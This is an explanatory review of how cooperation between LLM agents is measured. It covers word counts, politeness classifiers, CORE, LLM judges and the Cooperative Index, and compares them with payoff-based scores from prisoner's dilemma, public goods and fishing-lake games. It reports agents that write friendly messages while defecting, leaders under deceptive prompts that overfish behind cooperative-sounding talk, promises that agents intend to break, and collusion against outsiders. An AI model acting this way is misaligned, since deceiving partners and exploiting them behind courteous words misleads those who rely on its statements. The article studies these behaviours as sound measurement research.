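# Politeness and Acknowledgment as Measures of Cooperation Between AI Agents

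## The words, the games and what counts as cooperation

Researchers can study groups of AI agents through what the agents write to one another and what they do. Some studies measure cooperation by how often agents agree, acknowledge, thank or apologise in their messages. But an agent can write "thank you, I value our partnership" and then choose the move that gives it the highest payoff and leaves its partner with nothing. Its message would still add to the count of friendly phrases. Experiments can show how often this happens and whether it is often enough to make the measure unreliable. Understanding those experiments requires clear definitions of a few terms that people often use loosely, especially "cooperation".

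### Agents and their messages

A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns from vast amounts of text how to produce more text, which is all it can do by itself. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as something that performs actions, observes their effects and adapts to the feedback. To turn a language model into an agent, engineers wrap it in code called a harness, which builds the model's prompts, processes its answers, keeps track of the situation and calls other software. When an LLM agent "makes a move" in a game, the harness sends the model the rules and the play so far, the model writes a reply, and the harness extracts the move from that reply. The harness also passes messages between agents by copying what one model wrote into another model's next prompt.

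Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) print their prompts in full in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*. In their two-player game, each round began with a prompt that gave the agent the payoffs, the history and the opponent's latest message. The agent reasoned step by step and ended with a line naming its action. Another prompt then reminded the agent which action it had chosen and asked for one sentence to send to the opponent. The opponent saw that sentence before its next decision but never saw the reasoning.

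Private reasoning is the text a model writes before acting that the other agents do not see; a message is what it sends them. Private reasoning is also text the model produces, so it is not necessarily the truth behind the message. Tirapongprasert and colleagues trained a classifier on the words in the private reasoning of some agents that had instructions to deceive, and it did no better than chance at recognising which promises those agents meant to break.

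Nearly all the messages in such experiments are what economists call cheap talk. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) describes it as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable messages that may affect the listener's beliefs". Sending such a message doesn't itself change anyone's payoff, but it can matter a great deal because a listener who believes it may act differently, and that does change payoffs. An apology usually counts as cheap talk. In one of the experiments in *From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026), however, an agent that apologised could also take over some of its partner's penalty points, so the apology could change payoffs directly.

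### Courtesy markers, promises and politeness theory

A courtesy marker is a word or phrase that expresses politeness, acknowledgment, agreement, thanks or apology without committing the speaker to an action. "Thank you for your patience last round" is an example. Unlike a courtesy marker, a promise such as "I will cooperate next round" states what the speaker will do, so anyone with the record of moves can check whether the speaker kept it.

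Real messages mix courtesy and commitment. In one game that Tirapongprasert and colleagues describe, an agent announced that it was defecting and added, "I hope we can both cooperate moving forward." This is friendly and mentions cooperation, but it doesn't commit the agent to anything. "Agreed" is even harder to classify, because it is a promise in reply to "let's both cooperate next round" but only a courtesy in reply to "trust matters in this game."

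The standard account of why people bother with courtesy comes from Brown and Levinson (1987), in *Politeness*, who built a general model of polite speech from detailed study of Tamil in south India, Tzeltal in Mexico, and British and American English. Its central idea is face, a person's public self-image. Positive face is the wish to be liked and approved of. Negative face is the wish to be left free to act. Requests, criticism and disagreement all threaten one or the other, and speakers choose how much to soften the blow. Take an agent that wants its partner to stop defecting. It has four strategies:

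- Bald on-record, with no softening at all: "Stop defecting."
- Positive politeness, which affirms the listener: "We make a good team, so let's get back to cooperating."
- Negative politeness, which plays down the imposition: "Sorry to raise this, but would you perhaps consider cooperating?"
- Off-record, which hints and leaves the listener to work it out: "These last few rounds have been expensive."

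*Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the four politeness strategies to LLM agents. It explains that the choice of strategy depends on the power and social distance between the speakers and on how much one asks of the other.

This theory describes how speakers manage social friction. It does not imply that polite speakers cooperate, and politeness often hides a lack of agreement. For instance, patients in general practice have accepted a student observer out of politeness when they would have preferred to see the doctor alone. The theory also differs from the definitions above because it counts offers and promises as forms of positive politeness. For measuring cooperation, it is better to separate them, because only a promise can be compared with a later move.

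There are two more reasons not to read too much into a polite phrase. First, people lose a little face when they apologise and admit a debt when they thank someone, but an LLM agent doesn't obviously lose anything by using the same words. Second, scholars have disputed how well the theory applies across cultures. Brown (2017), in *Politeness and impoliteness*, describes how the field has shifted towards treating politeness as something people negotiate within an interaction and a culture. This suggests that a fixed list of polite words will miss some courtesy and count some rudeness as courtesy.

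Models also have politeness habits of their own. Zhao and Hawkins (2025), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, asked people and three LLMs to give feedback on performances of varying quality, such as a presentation. The models relied on hedging and indirectness even where people preferred compliments and warmth. In a multiple-choice version of the task, models sometimes kept the softened wording when instructed only to be informative. Zhao and Hawkins suggest that training models to be helpful and harmless may explain this pattern. If so, an agent would use some of the courtesy in its messages with any partner, whatever it planned to do.

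### The prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game

Most of the evidence comes from two games. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Tirapongprasert and colleagues used the familiar payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | You get 3, partner gets 3 | You get 0, partner gets 5 |
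| **You defect** | You get 5, partner gets 0 | You get 1, partner gets 1 |

Defecting earns you 5 instead of 3 if your partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if your partner defects. Defecting is better for each player either way, so two players who reason like this get 1 each when they could have had 3. Any payoffs ranked in the same order produce the dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) notes that some writers also require mutual cooperation to earn each player at least the average of the highest and lowest payoffs. Here that average is 2.5, so the players cannot beat steady cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other.

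Defection is generally the move that benefits the agent who makes it at the expense of the other agents. A promise to cooperate does not remove the temptation to defect. Farrell and Rabin imagine a worker in this kind of dilemma who tells a colleague, "I will put in high effort; I expect you to do the same." The worker wants the colleague to believe this whether or not it is true, and has no reason to follow through.

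Repetition changes the incentives because a player can reward or punish what the other did before. Suppose both players follow a strategy called GRIM, which means cooperating until the other defects and then defecting for good. Tirapongprasert and colleagues told their agents that after each round there was a 70% chance of another. If so, a game lasts 1/(1 − 0.7), or about 3.3 rounds on average, and steady cooperation earns 3 × 3.33 = 10 points. A player who defects at once gets 5 points, then 1 point in each of the 2.33 further rounds it can expect, for a total of about 7.3. With these payoffs, cooperation earns more whenever the chance of another round is above one half. A purely selfish agent can therefore have good reason to cooperate. The calculation ignores accidental moves, however, and it does not show that players will cooperate, since two players who always defect also have no reason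 to change.

The public goods game extends the problem to a group. Each player decides how much to put into a common pot, the experimenter multiplies the pot, and everyone gets an equal share regardless of what they put in. Suppose four players hold 10 tokens each and the experimenter doubles the pot. If all four give everything, each ends with 20. If one gives nothing, that player ends with 25 and the others with 15. Each token given returns only half a token to the giver, so everyone is tempted to let the others contribute. Defection in this game is usually called free-riding, and it is harder to punish than in the two-player game because a contributor who stops giving hurts the other contributors as well.

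Tirapongprasert and colleagues used a version about apples and pollution. In each round, four agents each chose to harvest or to clean. Harvesters split the apples equally, and cleaners earned nothing. Eight units of waste arrived every round and each cleaner removed four, so two cleaners could keep the pollution steady. With fewer, the waste built up and the apple crop shrank, eventually to zero.

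### Four meanings of "cooperation"

In a study's results, "more cooperation" could mean that the agents had a friendly manner, made cooperative moves, reached a good joint result, or intended to help. These often occur together, which is why the word covers them all, but the experiments include cases where one occurs without another.

Agents can make cooperative moves without expressing any courtesy. In one of the prisoner's dilemma games that Tirapongprasert and colleagues ran without messages, two agents cooperated for the first few rounds, but a score based on courtesy would have had no polite language to count.

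More cooperative moves don't guarantee a better result either. In the apple game, the cooperative move is cleaning. A group of three agents with neutral instructions and one with benevolent instructions earned a total of 9.38 points per round when they could not talk, and 8.38 when they could. With three benevolent agents and one neutral one, the total fell from 9.19 to 8.67. Tirapongprasert and colleagues attribute this to agents coordinating to clean so much that they left apples unharvested. A count of cooperative moves would rate these groups higher when they talked, even though they earned less.

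Intention is the hardest of the four to measure. In the same experiments, the software reversed each agent's chosen action with a probability of 10% to imitate accidental mistakes. An agent could decide to cooperate, say so honestly, and still be recorded as defecting. Its partner could not tell from the move alone whether the defection was deliberate, but the researchers could, because they had logged the original choice. Conversely, as the GRIM calculation shows, an agent may cooperate round after round only because it would lose more later by defecting than it would gain immediately.

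Ufeoshi and colleagues do not treat an apology followed by defection as proof of insincerity. They asked for the apology and the next move in separate prompts, and where the two conflict, they report a mismatch between language and behaviour without claiming to know the cause. This is a sensible default because deception, confusion or an accident could each produce a language-action mismatch, in which a cooperative message is paired with an uncooperative move.

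### When a proxy misleads

A proxy is something researchers measure in place of something they care about but cannot easily observe. Courtesy is an attractive proxy for cooperation because the text is always available and polite phrases are easy to count. A noisy proxy for cooperation is still useful if it tends to rise when cooperation rises. It misleads when it can change while cooperation stays the same, or when agents can produce it just as easily without cooperating.

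Li and colleagues studied agents playing Werewolf, a game in which two of seven players are secretly werewolves who try to eliminate the rest, while the others try to identify them through discussion. In natural play, 88% of the remarks that threatened someone's face were bald on-record, meaning blunt and unsoftened, and players' politeness did not differ by role. Politeness was therefore no use as a proxy for cooperation in these games, because it didn't show which side a player was on.

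A proxy can also rank agents in the wrong order. A courtesy score places an agent that thanks its partner every round but always defects above one that always cooperates but never says anything pleasant. Moves are also a proxy when the aim is to measure results or intentions, as the over-cleaned orchard and the accidental reversals show, so scores built on moves and payoffs need checking too.

Collusion is coordination among some agents that harms outsiders or undermines the objective the agents were given. In an example from Farrell and Rabin, one of two rival producers proposes, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine." If the other agrees and keeps its word, the two cooperate with each other and harm their customers.

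## Cooperation scores computed from agents' words

Scoring cooperation from text requires a rule that turns messages into numbers. One is a lexical measure, which looks for listed words or patterns, or applies a classifier trained on examples. Another is an LLM judge, a language model that rates or classifies what the agents wrote. Both are practical to run over huge numbers of messages, but few studies of LLM agents use such a score as their main measure of cooperation. Most use it to describe how the agents talk, and take their main result from moves, payoffs or the state of the task.

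### From a message to a number

A cooperation score might count the words "thanks" and "agreed" in a message such as "Thanks! Agreed, I'll take the north side." The researcher first has to decide which text to score, because polite words in a model's private reasoning would inflate the count even though no other agent sees them. For this reason, Zhang, Wang and colleagues scored only the last paragraph of each reply when they had pairs of models reply to forum posts (*Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior*, 2026).

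A program then searches the text for the words on a list. Here it finds "thanks" and "agreed". It records either that the message contains a match or how many matches it contains. The researcher then averages the results over all the messages or divides the number of matches by the total number of words.

That last choice can change which agent looks more agreeable. If the score is matches divided by words, the one-word message "Agreed" gets 100%. "Agreed, I'll cover the left half while you take the right" is much more useful to a partner but gets 9%, because only one of its eleven words is on the list. A yes-or-no count gives both messages the same score.

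### Word lists and patterns

*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) presents ALEM, a benchmark that puts three agents in a survival world where they mine, build, craft and fight. Some tasks require several agents to act together. The paper prints its word lists in full. The politeness list is "please", "thanks", "thank you" and "ty". The acknowledgment list is "ok", "okay", "got it", "copy", "acknowledged", "agreed", "sounds good", "on it", "will do" and "roger".

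They also used patterns, which programmers usually write as regular expressions. A regular expression describes a set of strings. For example, a pattern for "two whole numbers separated by a comma" finds map coordinates whatever the numbers are. Another of their patterns finds instructions by looking for an action verb at the start of a sentence, with or without "Agent 1," before it.

On the hardest setting, 20.9% of messages from Google's Gemma 4 contained a polite word, compared with 14.0% from the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro. Acknowledgments appeared in 6.1% of Gemma's messages and 5.3% of Gemini's. But the Gemini team earned 17.5% of the available coordination reward, and the Gemma team earned 8.8%. When Tessera and colleagues cut back the models' reasoning, Gemma's rate of polite messages rose to 27.1% and Gemini's fell to 10.4%, though the rates varied a lot between runs. Both teams coordinated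 worse. These results show that a count of polite words can rank teams in the wrong order, but two models are too few to show that politeness harms coordination.

Lists also match words used for other purposes. ALEM's main action is named "Do", so "Agent 2 will do the tree next turn" contains the acknowledgment "will do" but describes a teammate's plans. "There's a zombie on it" contains "on it", another acknowledgment. The table below shows four more errors, which come from applying a simple list containing "great", "thanks" and "agree" to invented messages from agents who share a fishing lake.

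| Message | What the list finds | What the agent is doing |
|---|---|---|
| "Great, thanks for emptying the lake." | Praise and thanks | Complaining sarcastically |
| "I cannot agree to that." | Agreement | Refusing |
| "Thanks, everyone! I'm taking 40 fish." | Thanks | Overfishing |
| "Five each. Lake recovers." | Nothing | Proposing a sustainable limit |

The negation is fairly easy to fix, for instance by ignoring "agree" when "cannot" comes just before it. Sarcasm is harder to handle because the clue is often in the situation, not the sentence. No improvement to the list can fix the third case, because the agent really did thank everyone and only the size of its catch shows a problem. In ALEM, one Gemma agent wrote "Almost there, thanks for waiting" on a step when it could not act.

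Researchers can check a list by comparing its results with the judgments of a person or an LLM judge. They usually report Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Correcting for chance matters because most messages lack any given behaviour. If two raters each mark 5% of messages at random, they agree on about 90% of them, but their kappa is 0.

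Zhang and colleagues checked their lists of cues against an LLM judge, using 30,000 judgments for each of three sets of conversations. The lists had 26 cues for challenging the previous speaker, 19 for repairing a misunderstanding and 18 for hedging (softening a claim). The challenge and repair lists agreed with the judge hardly better than chance, with kappas of 0.05 or less. The hedging list's kappa was 0.70 on models from four different families, 0.38 on a set of models all built from the same Llama base, and 0.14 on a similar set built from Qwen. The researchers therefore based their main result on hedging alone. The judge may have made some of the errors, but a list that works on one group of models may not work on another.

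Word lists can measure a behaviour well when it has a distinctive vocabulary. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) used dictionaries in 16 languages to find protective and sexual language in conversations between agents, and the counts agreed closely with manual annotation of 200 utterances (kappas above 0.85). According to the paper, the dictionaries miss metaphor, roundabout wording and new phrases, particularly when agents under pressure express themselves indirectly. A list of agreement words would likewise miss an agent that only hints at an agreement.

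### Politeness classifiers

A trained classifier replaces the fixed list with weights learned from examples. Researchers at Stanford University built the best-known politeness classifier in 2013. They asked people to rate the politeness of thousands of requests written by Wikipedia editors and Stack Exchange users to one another, then trained a program to predict the ratings from the words and from cues suggested by politeness theory, such as thanks, apologies, hedges and indirect questions. Such a program can learn that "could you" is usually more polite than "you need to", even though neither phrase contains a courtesy word.

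The classifier estimates how polite a reader would find a request. It has no information about whether the request is fair or what the writer does next. For example, the request "Would you mind letting me have your share as well? Thank you so much!" contains several strong signs of politeness, but it asks the partner to accept being exploited.

Agents also write differently from the people in the training data. Questions appeared in fewer than 2% of the ALEM messages that Tessera and colleagues examined. The agents mostly announced intentions, asked for help and gave one another instructions, so a classifier trained on human requests would be scoring text largely unlike its training data.

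A model's training and its partner can change the cues too. Zhang and colleagues compared four versions of one Llama model that differed only in their later training. A version trained on a reasoning model's outputs hedged in 34% of its replies to a copy of itself, but in 16% of its replies to two of the other versions. These were forum replies with no payoffs, so no agent could gain by defecting. A politeness score that includes hedging could therefore differ between two pairs of agents for reasons unrelated to cooperation.

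### CORE, a formula for dialogue quality

Other measures use the shape of the whole conversation. Pandey, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CORE*, propose a score between 0 and 1 that multiplies three quantities:

CORE = (H / log K) × (1 − r)^α × (1 − s)^β

The method sorts the dialogue into clusters of similar content, and H is the entropy of those clusters. H is zero when all the content falls into one cluster and highest when it is spread evenly over them. Dividing by log K, where K is the maximum number of clusters, scales H to between 0 and 1. The quantity r is the share of short word sequences that repeat, and s is the average similarity in meaning between consecutive messages. The exponents α and β come from the dialogues. α reflects how much a few common words dominate, and β reflects how quickly new words keep appearing.

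For example, a normalised entropy of 0.8, a repetition share of 0.4, a similarity of 0.5, and exponents of 2 and 0.6 give a score of 0.8 × 0.6² × 0.5^0.6, or about 0.19. These values are close to the averages for cooperative dialogues. If the repetition share rose to 0.7, the score would fall to about 0.05.

Pandey and colleagues applied the CORE formula to 5,760 dialogues between eight small open models. Each dialogue opened with an instruction to solve a puzzle together, to outwit an opponent in a negotiation, or to chat. Casual chat averaged 0.247, cooperative dialogues 0.163, and competitive dialogues 0.155. The difference between the last two is small compared with the variation within each condition, so CORE hardly distinguishes agents told to cooperate from agents told to compete. It is useful for measuring variety in language, which is what it was designed to do. For example, two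 agents stuck in a loop of offering each other "a great deal" scored 0.004.

However, varied language can be a poor sign of cooperation. Partners who confirm a meeting point, repeat the agreed time and use the same name for the same object are coordinating well, but the repetition lowers their CORE score.

The cooperative condition also had no puzzle. The agents received only an instruction to solve one and made up the rest. In one sample dialogue from a longer version of *CORE* (Pandey, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the agents describe imaginary pieces, announce that they have found the perfect match and congratulate each other on their teamwork. The dialogue scored 0.285, well above the cooperative average. The longer version also reports that agreement words were more frequent in casual chat than in the cooperative dialogues, so a measure based on those words would have ranked casual chat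 as more cooperative than joint problem-solving.

### LLM judges and rubrics for collaborativeness

An LLM judge reads the text along with written instructions and returns a label or a score. Because it reads whole sentences, it should usually recognise "I cannot agree" as a refusal, and it can credit a short message that contains a useful plan.

Tessera and colleagues added a model as a judge to their word lists for this reason. The word "next" does not show that a message contains a plan, they noted, so they told the judge to mark a function only when the text performed it. The judge found that 39.1% of Gemini's messages proposed or referred to a joint target, compared with 30.6% of Gemma's, and that 35.7% coordinated timing, compared with 21.7%. Gemini used fewer polite words, but more of its messages did what joint tasks require. The judge was fairly consistent when it labelled the same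 items twice, but nobody measured its agreement with human readers, and it belonged to the same model family as Gemini.

In studies that compare judges with people, how closely they match depends on what the judge has to find. *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?* (2026) defines a "phatic" message as one with fewer than 15 words and no substantive content. A Gemini judge and a human annotator agreed almost perfectly on this label, with a kappa of 0.93. The codebook counts a message as agreement only if the speaker also names the agent it agrees with, which excludes a stray "okay". Judges can evidently separate empty courtesies from useful short messages when instructed to.

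Broad qualities are harder to score. In *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors*, Kamoi, Godbole and colleagues (2026) had models write continuations of 300 real meetings and debates, and a judge rated each one for "collaborativeness" from 1 to 10. Under the rubric, surface agreement in which people barely build on each other's ideas scores 5 or 6. A 10 requires participants to support one another throughout, with full agreement on logic and facts and no contradictions.

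The real human continuations scored 5.7, while the models' versions, written with ordinary instructions, scored between 8.6 and 9.9. The models' scores mostly reflect how rarely the simulated speakers misunderstood, interrupted or evaded one another. Kamoi and colleagues wanted realistic conversations, so they treated the high scores as a failure. Measuring cooperation this way raises a different problem, because contradicting a colleague can be cooperative. Pointing out that a plan exceeds the budget, for example, may be the most helpful remark in a meeting. Under the rubric's opening definition, only "unwarranted" disagreement counts against cooperation, so the judge has to work out who is right.

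An average rating can also hide problems in individual conversations. After training on human conversations, one model matched the human score of 5.7, but in some of its meetings the speakers kept saying "Exactly", "That's right" and "Okay" to one another when there was nothing left to agree about. This was visible in a separate count of repetitive turns but not in the overall score.

The judge's ratings of collaborativeness correlated at 0.59 with those of human annotators, compared with 0.44 between annotators. So the judge did about as well as a person at rating a quality on which people agree only moderately.

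### The Cooperative Index

The clearest case of a text score with "cooperative" in its name is in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026). In its simulation, eight agents share a lake that holds up to 100 units of fish. Each agent privately decides how much to catch, the remaining stock grows by a random factor that averages two, and the agents discuss what happened. The simulation ends if the stock falls too low. With a full lake and average growth, all eight agents can catch 6.25 units each and the lake will refill completely.

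Some groups had a leader with a fixed personality. A Prosocial leader aims for everyone to do well, an Altruistic leader sacrifices its own catch for others, an Individualistic leader acts only for itself, and a Competitive leader tries to do better than the rest.

An LLM judge sorts each utterance a leader makes in discussion into categories according to the reasons it gives. Five categories count as cooperative: arguments for cooperation, moral considerations, reputation concerns, social norms and psychological factors. Others, such as payoff maximisation, free-riding and risk aversion, do not. Each utterance is scored as either cooperative or not, and the index is the share of a leader's utterances that are cooperative, so 72 out of 100 gives 0.72.

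Faulkner and colleagues ran the groups under two instructions. The truthful one asked agents to be honest and explain their reasoning. The deceptive one told them to feel free to conceal their reasoning or manipulate information in public. The table lists the index, the leaders' average catch, and the number of cycles, out of six, that the lake survived. Each pair gives the truthful result first. All figures are for groups of GPT-4o agents.

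| Leader | Cooperative Index | Leader's catch per cycle | Cycles survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial | 0.72 → 0.71 | 4.90 → 4.62 | 5.8 → 5.2 |
| Altruistic | 0.74 → 0.64 | 3.02 → 3.44 | 5.2 → 5.5 |
| Individualistic | 0.39 → 0.36 | 9.12 → 14.60 | 3.2 → 2.0 |
| Competitive | 0.36 → 0.36 | 34.73 → 42.50 | 1.1 → 1.0 |

(The paper's own table prints the two Prosocial index values in the opposite order from its text. The difference is negligible either way.)

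The index broadly matches the leaders' behavior. The two leaders who cared about the group scored about twice as high as the two who did not, and they caught far less. But each leader's prompt set both its way of speaking and its goals, so we would expect the two to match. This result is weaker evidence of how well the index works for an agent whose goals are unknown.

Faulkner and colleagues interpret the steady Prosocial score as a sign that most leaders keep up a "cooperative mask" whether or not they intend to deceive. The index cannot establish this, because the judge classifies the reasons a leader gives without checking whether they are true. The deceptive prompt also permitted deception without requiring it. The Prosocial leader's catch hardly changed and stayed below the sustainable limit, so it may have had no overfishing to conceal.

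The Individualistic leader is a better example of an agent's words hiding a change in its behaviour. Its catch rose by 60% under the deceptive prompt, but the fall in its index was too small to distinguish from chance.

The Altruistic leader's score fell from 0.74 to 0.64, a statistically significant drop, and Faulkner and colleagues conclude that its language became less cooperative. But the leader still took only about half the sustainable amount, and its groups lasted about as long as before. Anyone using the index to measure cooperation would therefore report a decline that did not appear in the catches. The leader also used more logical argument under the deceptive prompt, which could have moved some of its remarks out of the moral category. This can't fully explain the drop, because the Prosocial leader made a similar shift and kept its score.

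Some of the errors may come from the categories themselves. "If we each take five, the lake refills and we all earn more" is good advice, but a judge could reasonably file it under payoff maximisation. "I'm furious with Agent 3, so I'm taking 20" fits psychological factors, a category that covers frustration and distrust, and would count as cooperative. Three other models agreed closely with the main judge on 880 utterances, with an average kappa of 0.85. Different models therefore apply the categories in much the same way, but their agreement doesn't show that the categories measure cooperation. Poorly matched categories may help explain why 36% of the remarks by a Competitive leader that took more than a third of the lake in a cycle were counted as cooperative.

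### How common is text-based scoring?

Clear examples of studies that measure cooperation between LLM agents by counting thanks and acknowledgments are hard to find. Tessera and colleagues come closest. They count both but do not treat either as cooperation, and their scores come from the tasks the agents complete.

Several other studies use text as secondary evidence. *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025) sorts messages by type and finds that people ask more questions, while LLM agents use more of their messages to describe their plans. It mainly compares how well groups sustain a shared environment through disruptions, and the human groups did better. *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025) tracks message length and common words in games including the prisoner's dilemma. "Trust" and "cooperation" were among the common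 words, but they describe the subject of the game, and an agent also needs them to discuss defection.

| Study | What the researchers take from the words | Basis of the main result |
|---|---|---|
| Tirapongprasert and colleagues | Content of messages and reasoning | Payoffs, and how closely moves match known strategies |
| Tessera and colleagues | Polite words, acknowledgments, plans | Reward for completed tasks |
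| Faulkner and colleagues | Cooperative Index | Total catch and survival of the lake |
| *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* | Types of message | Resilience and sustainability |
| Pandey and colleagues | CORE, word frequencies | Variety of language |
| Zhang and colleagues | Hedging, challenge, repair | Hedging rates |
| Kamoi and colleagues | Collaborativeness, disruptive turns | The same scores, compared with human meetings |

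The first four studies measure cooperation or coordination through what agents do or achieve. The next two measure features of language but do not present these as cooperation. Only the last includes a judged score for something like cooperation among its main results, and it simulates human meetings in which no speaker could gain by defecting. These seven studies are not a random sample, so they cannot show what share of the field scores cooperation from text.

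Researchers are most tempted to compute cooperation scores from agents' words when there are no moves to count, as in open discussion. They also use LLM judges to look for collusion. Even studies that score moves depend on text at one point, because the harness has to extract the move from an agent's reply and can extract it incorrectly.

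## Cooperation scores computed from actions, payoffs and outcomes

Once the harness has extracted the moves, researchers can score cooperation without reading the messages, but they must decide what to do with a reply that contains no clear move. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), agents played the prisoner's dilemma without messages. When a reply contained no clear move, the researchers asked the model again up to twice, then recorded a defection. Unreadable replies could therefore only lower the measured cooperation, and the researchers capped such cases at 2% of decisions in each run.

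Suppose agents A and B play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. A cooperates every time. B cooperates four times, defects six times, and thanks A in every round. B's courtesy score, the share of its messages that contain a courtesy marker, is 100%.

### Counting cooperative moves

The simplest action-based measure is the cooperation rate:

cooperation rate = rounds in which the agent cooperates ÷ rounds played

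A's rate is 10/10, or 100%, and B's is 4/10, or 40%.

Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, also calculated the cooperation rate for first moves only. They withheld the opponent's identity in the first round of each match, so this rate measures how an agent treats a stranger. They named the moves "action a" and "action b" because the word "cooperate" might sway a model.

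In a public goods game, where agents choose how much to give, the equivalent is the contribution share:

contribution share = tokens the agents contribute ÷ tokens they could have contributed

Both totals cover all agents and all rounds. *The Power of Stories* (Großmann, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) used this score for groups of agents built on Meta's Llama 3.1. In the smallest groups, each of four agents received 10 tokens a round, and the software multiplied the tokens they gave by 1.5 and split the result equally among them. An agent that gives t tokens when the whole group gives G earns 10 − t + 1.5G/4 in that round.

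The contribution share measures how much the group gives in total, but not how contributions are divided among the agents. If three agents give all their tokens and the fourth gives none, the share is 75%. The contributors earn 11.25 each and the free-rider earns 21.25. If two agents give eight tokens each and the other two give seven each, the share is still 75% and the group still earns 55 in total, but the first two agents earn 13.25 each and the other two earn 14.25 each.

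Großmann and colleagues gave agents a short story before the game. When all four agents had the same story, stories about teamwork led to high contributions. When the researchers assigned stories at random, the agents that earned the most had received an instruction to maximise their own reward instead of a story.

### Joint payoffs and the exploitation gap

Payoff-based measures start from what the agents earn. In the ten-round game, A earns 3 points in each of the four rounds when B cooperates and nothing in the other six, for a total of 12. B earns 4 × 3 + 6 × 5 = 42. Together they earn 54 of a possible 60.

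Dividing 54 by 60 gives 90%, but that figure is too flattering, because two agents that always defect would still earn 20 points and score 33%. A normalised score removes this floor:

normalised joint payoff = (J − D) / (C − D)

The score is (J − D) / (C − D), where J is what the agents earn together, D is what they would earn if everyone always defected, and C is what they would earn if everyone always cooperated. If J is 54, D is 20 and C is 60, the score is (54 − 20) / (60 − 20) = 34/40, or 85%.

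That is still a high score for a game in which one agent exploited the other in most rounds. The pair earns 5 points in total when B exploits A, nearly as many as the 6 from mutual cooperation. Even if B had defected in all ten rounds and left A with nothing, the pair would have scored 75%.

The exploitation gap compares the two agents' payoffs:

exploitation gap = payoff of the agent that defects − payoff of the partner that cooperates

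B earns 5 points more than A in a single round of exploitation and 42 − 12 = 30 points more over the whole game. A earns only 2 points more than the 10 it would have earned if both had always defected. B received 32 of the 34 points that cooperation added.

Suppose instead that A and B both cooperate in four rounds and take turns exploiting each other in the remaining six, three times each. B still thanks A every round.

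| Score | B exploits A | They take turns |
|---|---|---|
| B's courtesy score | 100% | 100% |
| A's cooperation rate | 100% | 70% |
| B's cooperation rate | 40% | 70% |
| Average cooperation rate | 70% | 70% |
| A's payoff | 12 | 27 |
| B's payoff | 42 | 27 |
| Joint payoff | 54 | 54 |
| Normalised joint payoff | 85% | 85% |
| Exploitation gap | 30 | 0 |

The two games have the same courtesy score, the same average cooperation rate and the same values for both joint scores. The only payoff score that differs is the division between A and B.

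Comparing the two agents' cooperation rates also reveals the payoff gap. In this game the gap always equals 5 points times the difference in the number of rounds each agent cooperated, here 5 × (10 − 4) = 30. B's rate alone isn't enough, because if A had defected in the same six rounds as B, B's rate would still have been 40%, but both would have earned 18 points.

### CoopEval's results

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the normalised scale in *CoopEval* to compare ways of making cooperation worthwhile for selfish agents. They told six models to maximise their own points in four games: the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, the trust game and the traveler's dilemma. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest with another, who decides whether to share the return. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each name a price, and the one with the lower price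 gains a bonus at the other's expense.

The models played these games once with no additions and then under several mechanisms, which are rules that change the incentives. A score of 0 means the agents earned as much as they would have if everyone had defected, and 1 means they earned as much as they would have if everyone had fully cooperated. The last column comes from a simulation in which models that earn more gradually replace models that earn less.

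| Mechanism | What it adds | Average score | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | More rounds with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation | New partners, whose past moves are visible | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Extended reputation | Also the records of those partners' past partners | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Mediation | A third party that can play for those who delegate to it | 0.70 | 1.00 |
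| Contracts | Binding payments that depend on the moves | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Game theory predicts that repetition, extended reputation, mediation and contracts can all sustain full cooperation between rational players, so the large differences surprised the researchers. They also found that selection made cooperation more common under repetition, mediation and contracts, but even rarer without a mechanism.

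With no mechanism, the newer models nearly always defected, while the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in every game except the public goods game. GPT-4o scored −0.13, worse than if everyone had defected, and the other five models scored above zero. Much of the small positive average therefore comes from defectors gaining from GPT-4o's cooperation. In the ten-round example, the same calculation gives A a personal score of 0.10 and B a score of 1.60, for an average of 0.85.

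A score above 1 does not always indicate exploitation. Under contracts, which let agents transfer points to one another, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.14 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.56. Some of this difference may come from payments that both sides accepted. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" in this condition.

Normalised scores from different studies are also hard to compare. CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma used payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. With those payoffs, the same moves in A and B's ten rounds would score 70% instead of 85%.

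Finally, the scale covers only the players, so it cannot detect collusion. Studies of collusion use other measures, such as indices based on market profits.

### Matching play to known strategies

Two agents with the same cooperation rate can follow very different rules. One might retaliate against defection while the other defects at random. Researchers therefore compare each agent's moves with those of known strategies and count the mismatches:

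mismatches = rounds in which the agent's move differs from the move the strategy prescribes

Han and colleagues used four strategies:

- Always cooperate.
- Always defect.
- Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's previous move.
- Win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats its last move after a good payoff (5 or 3 in the example) and switches after a bad one (1 or 0).

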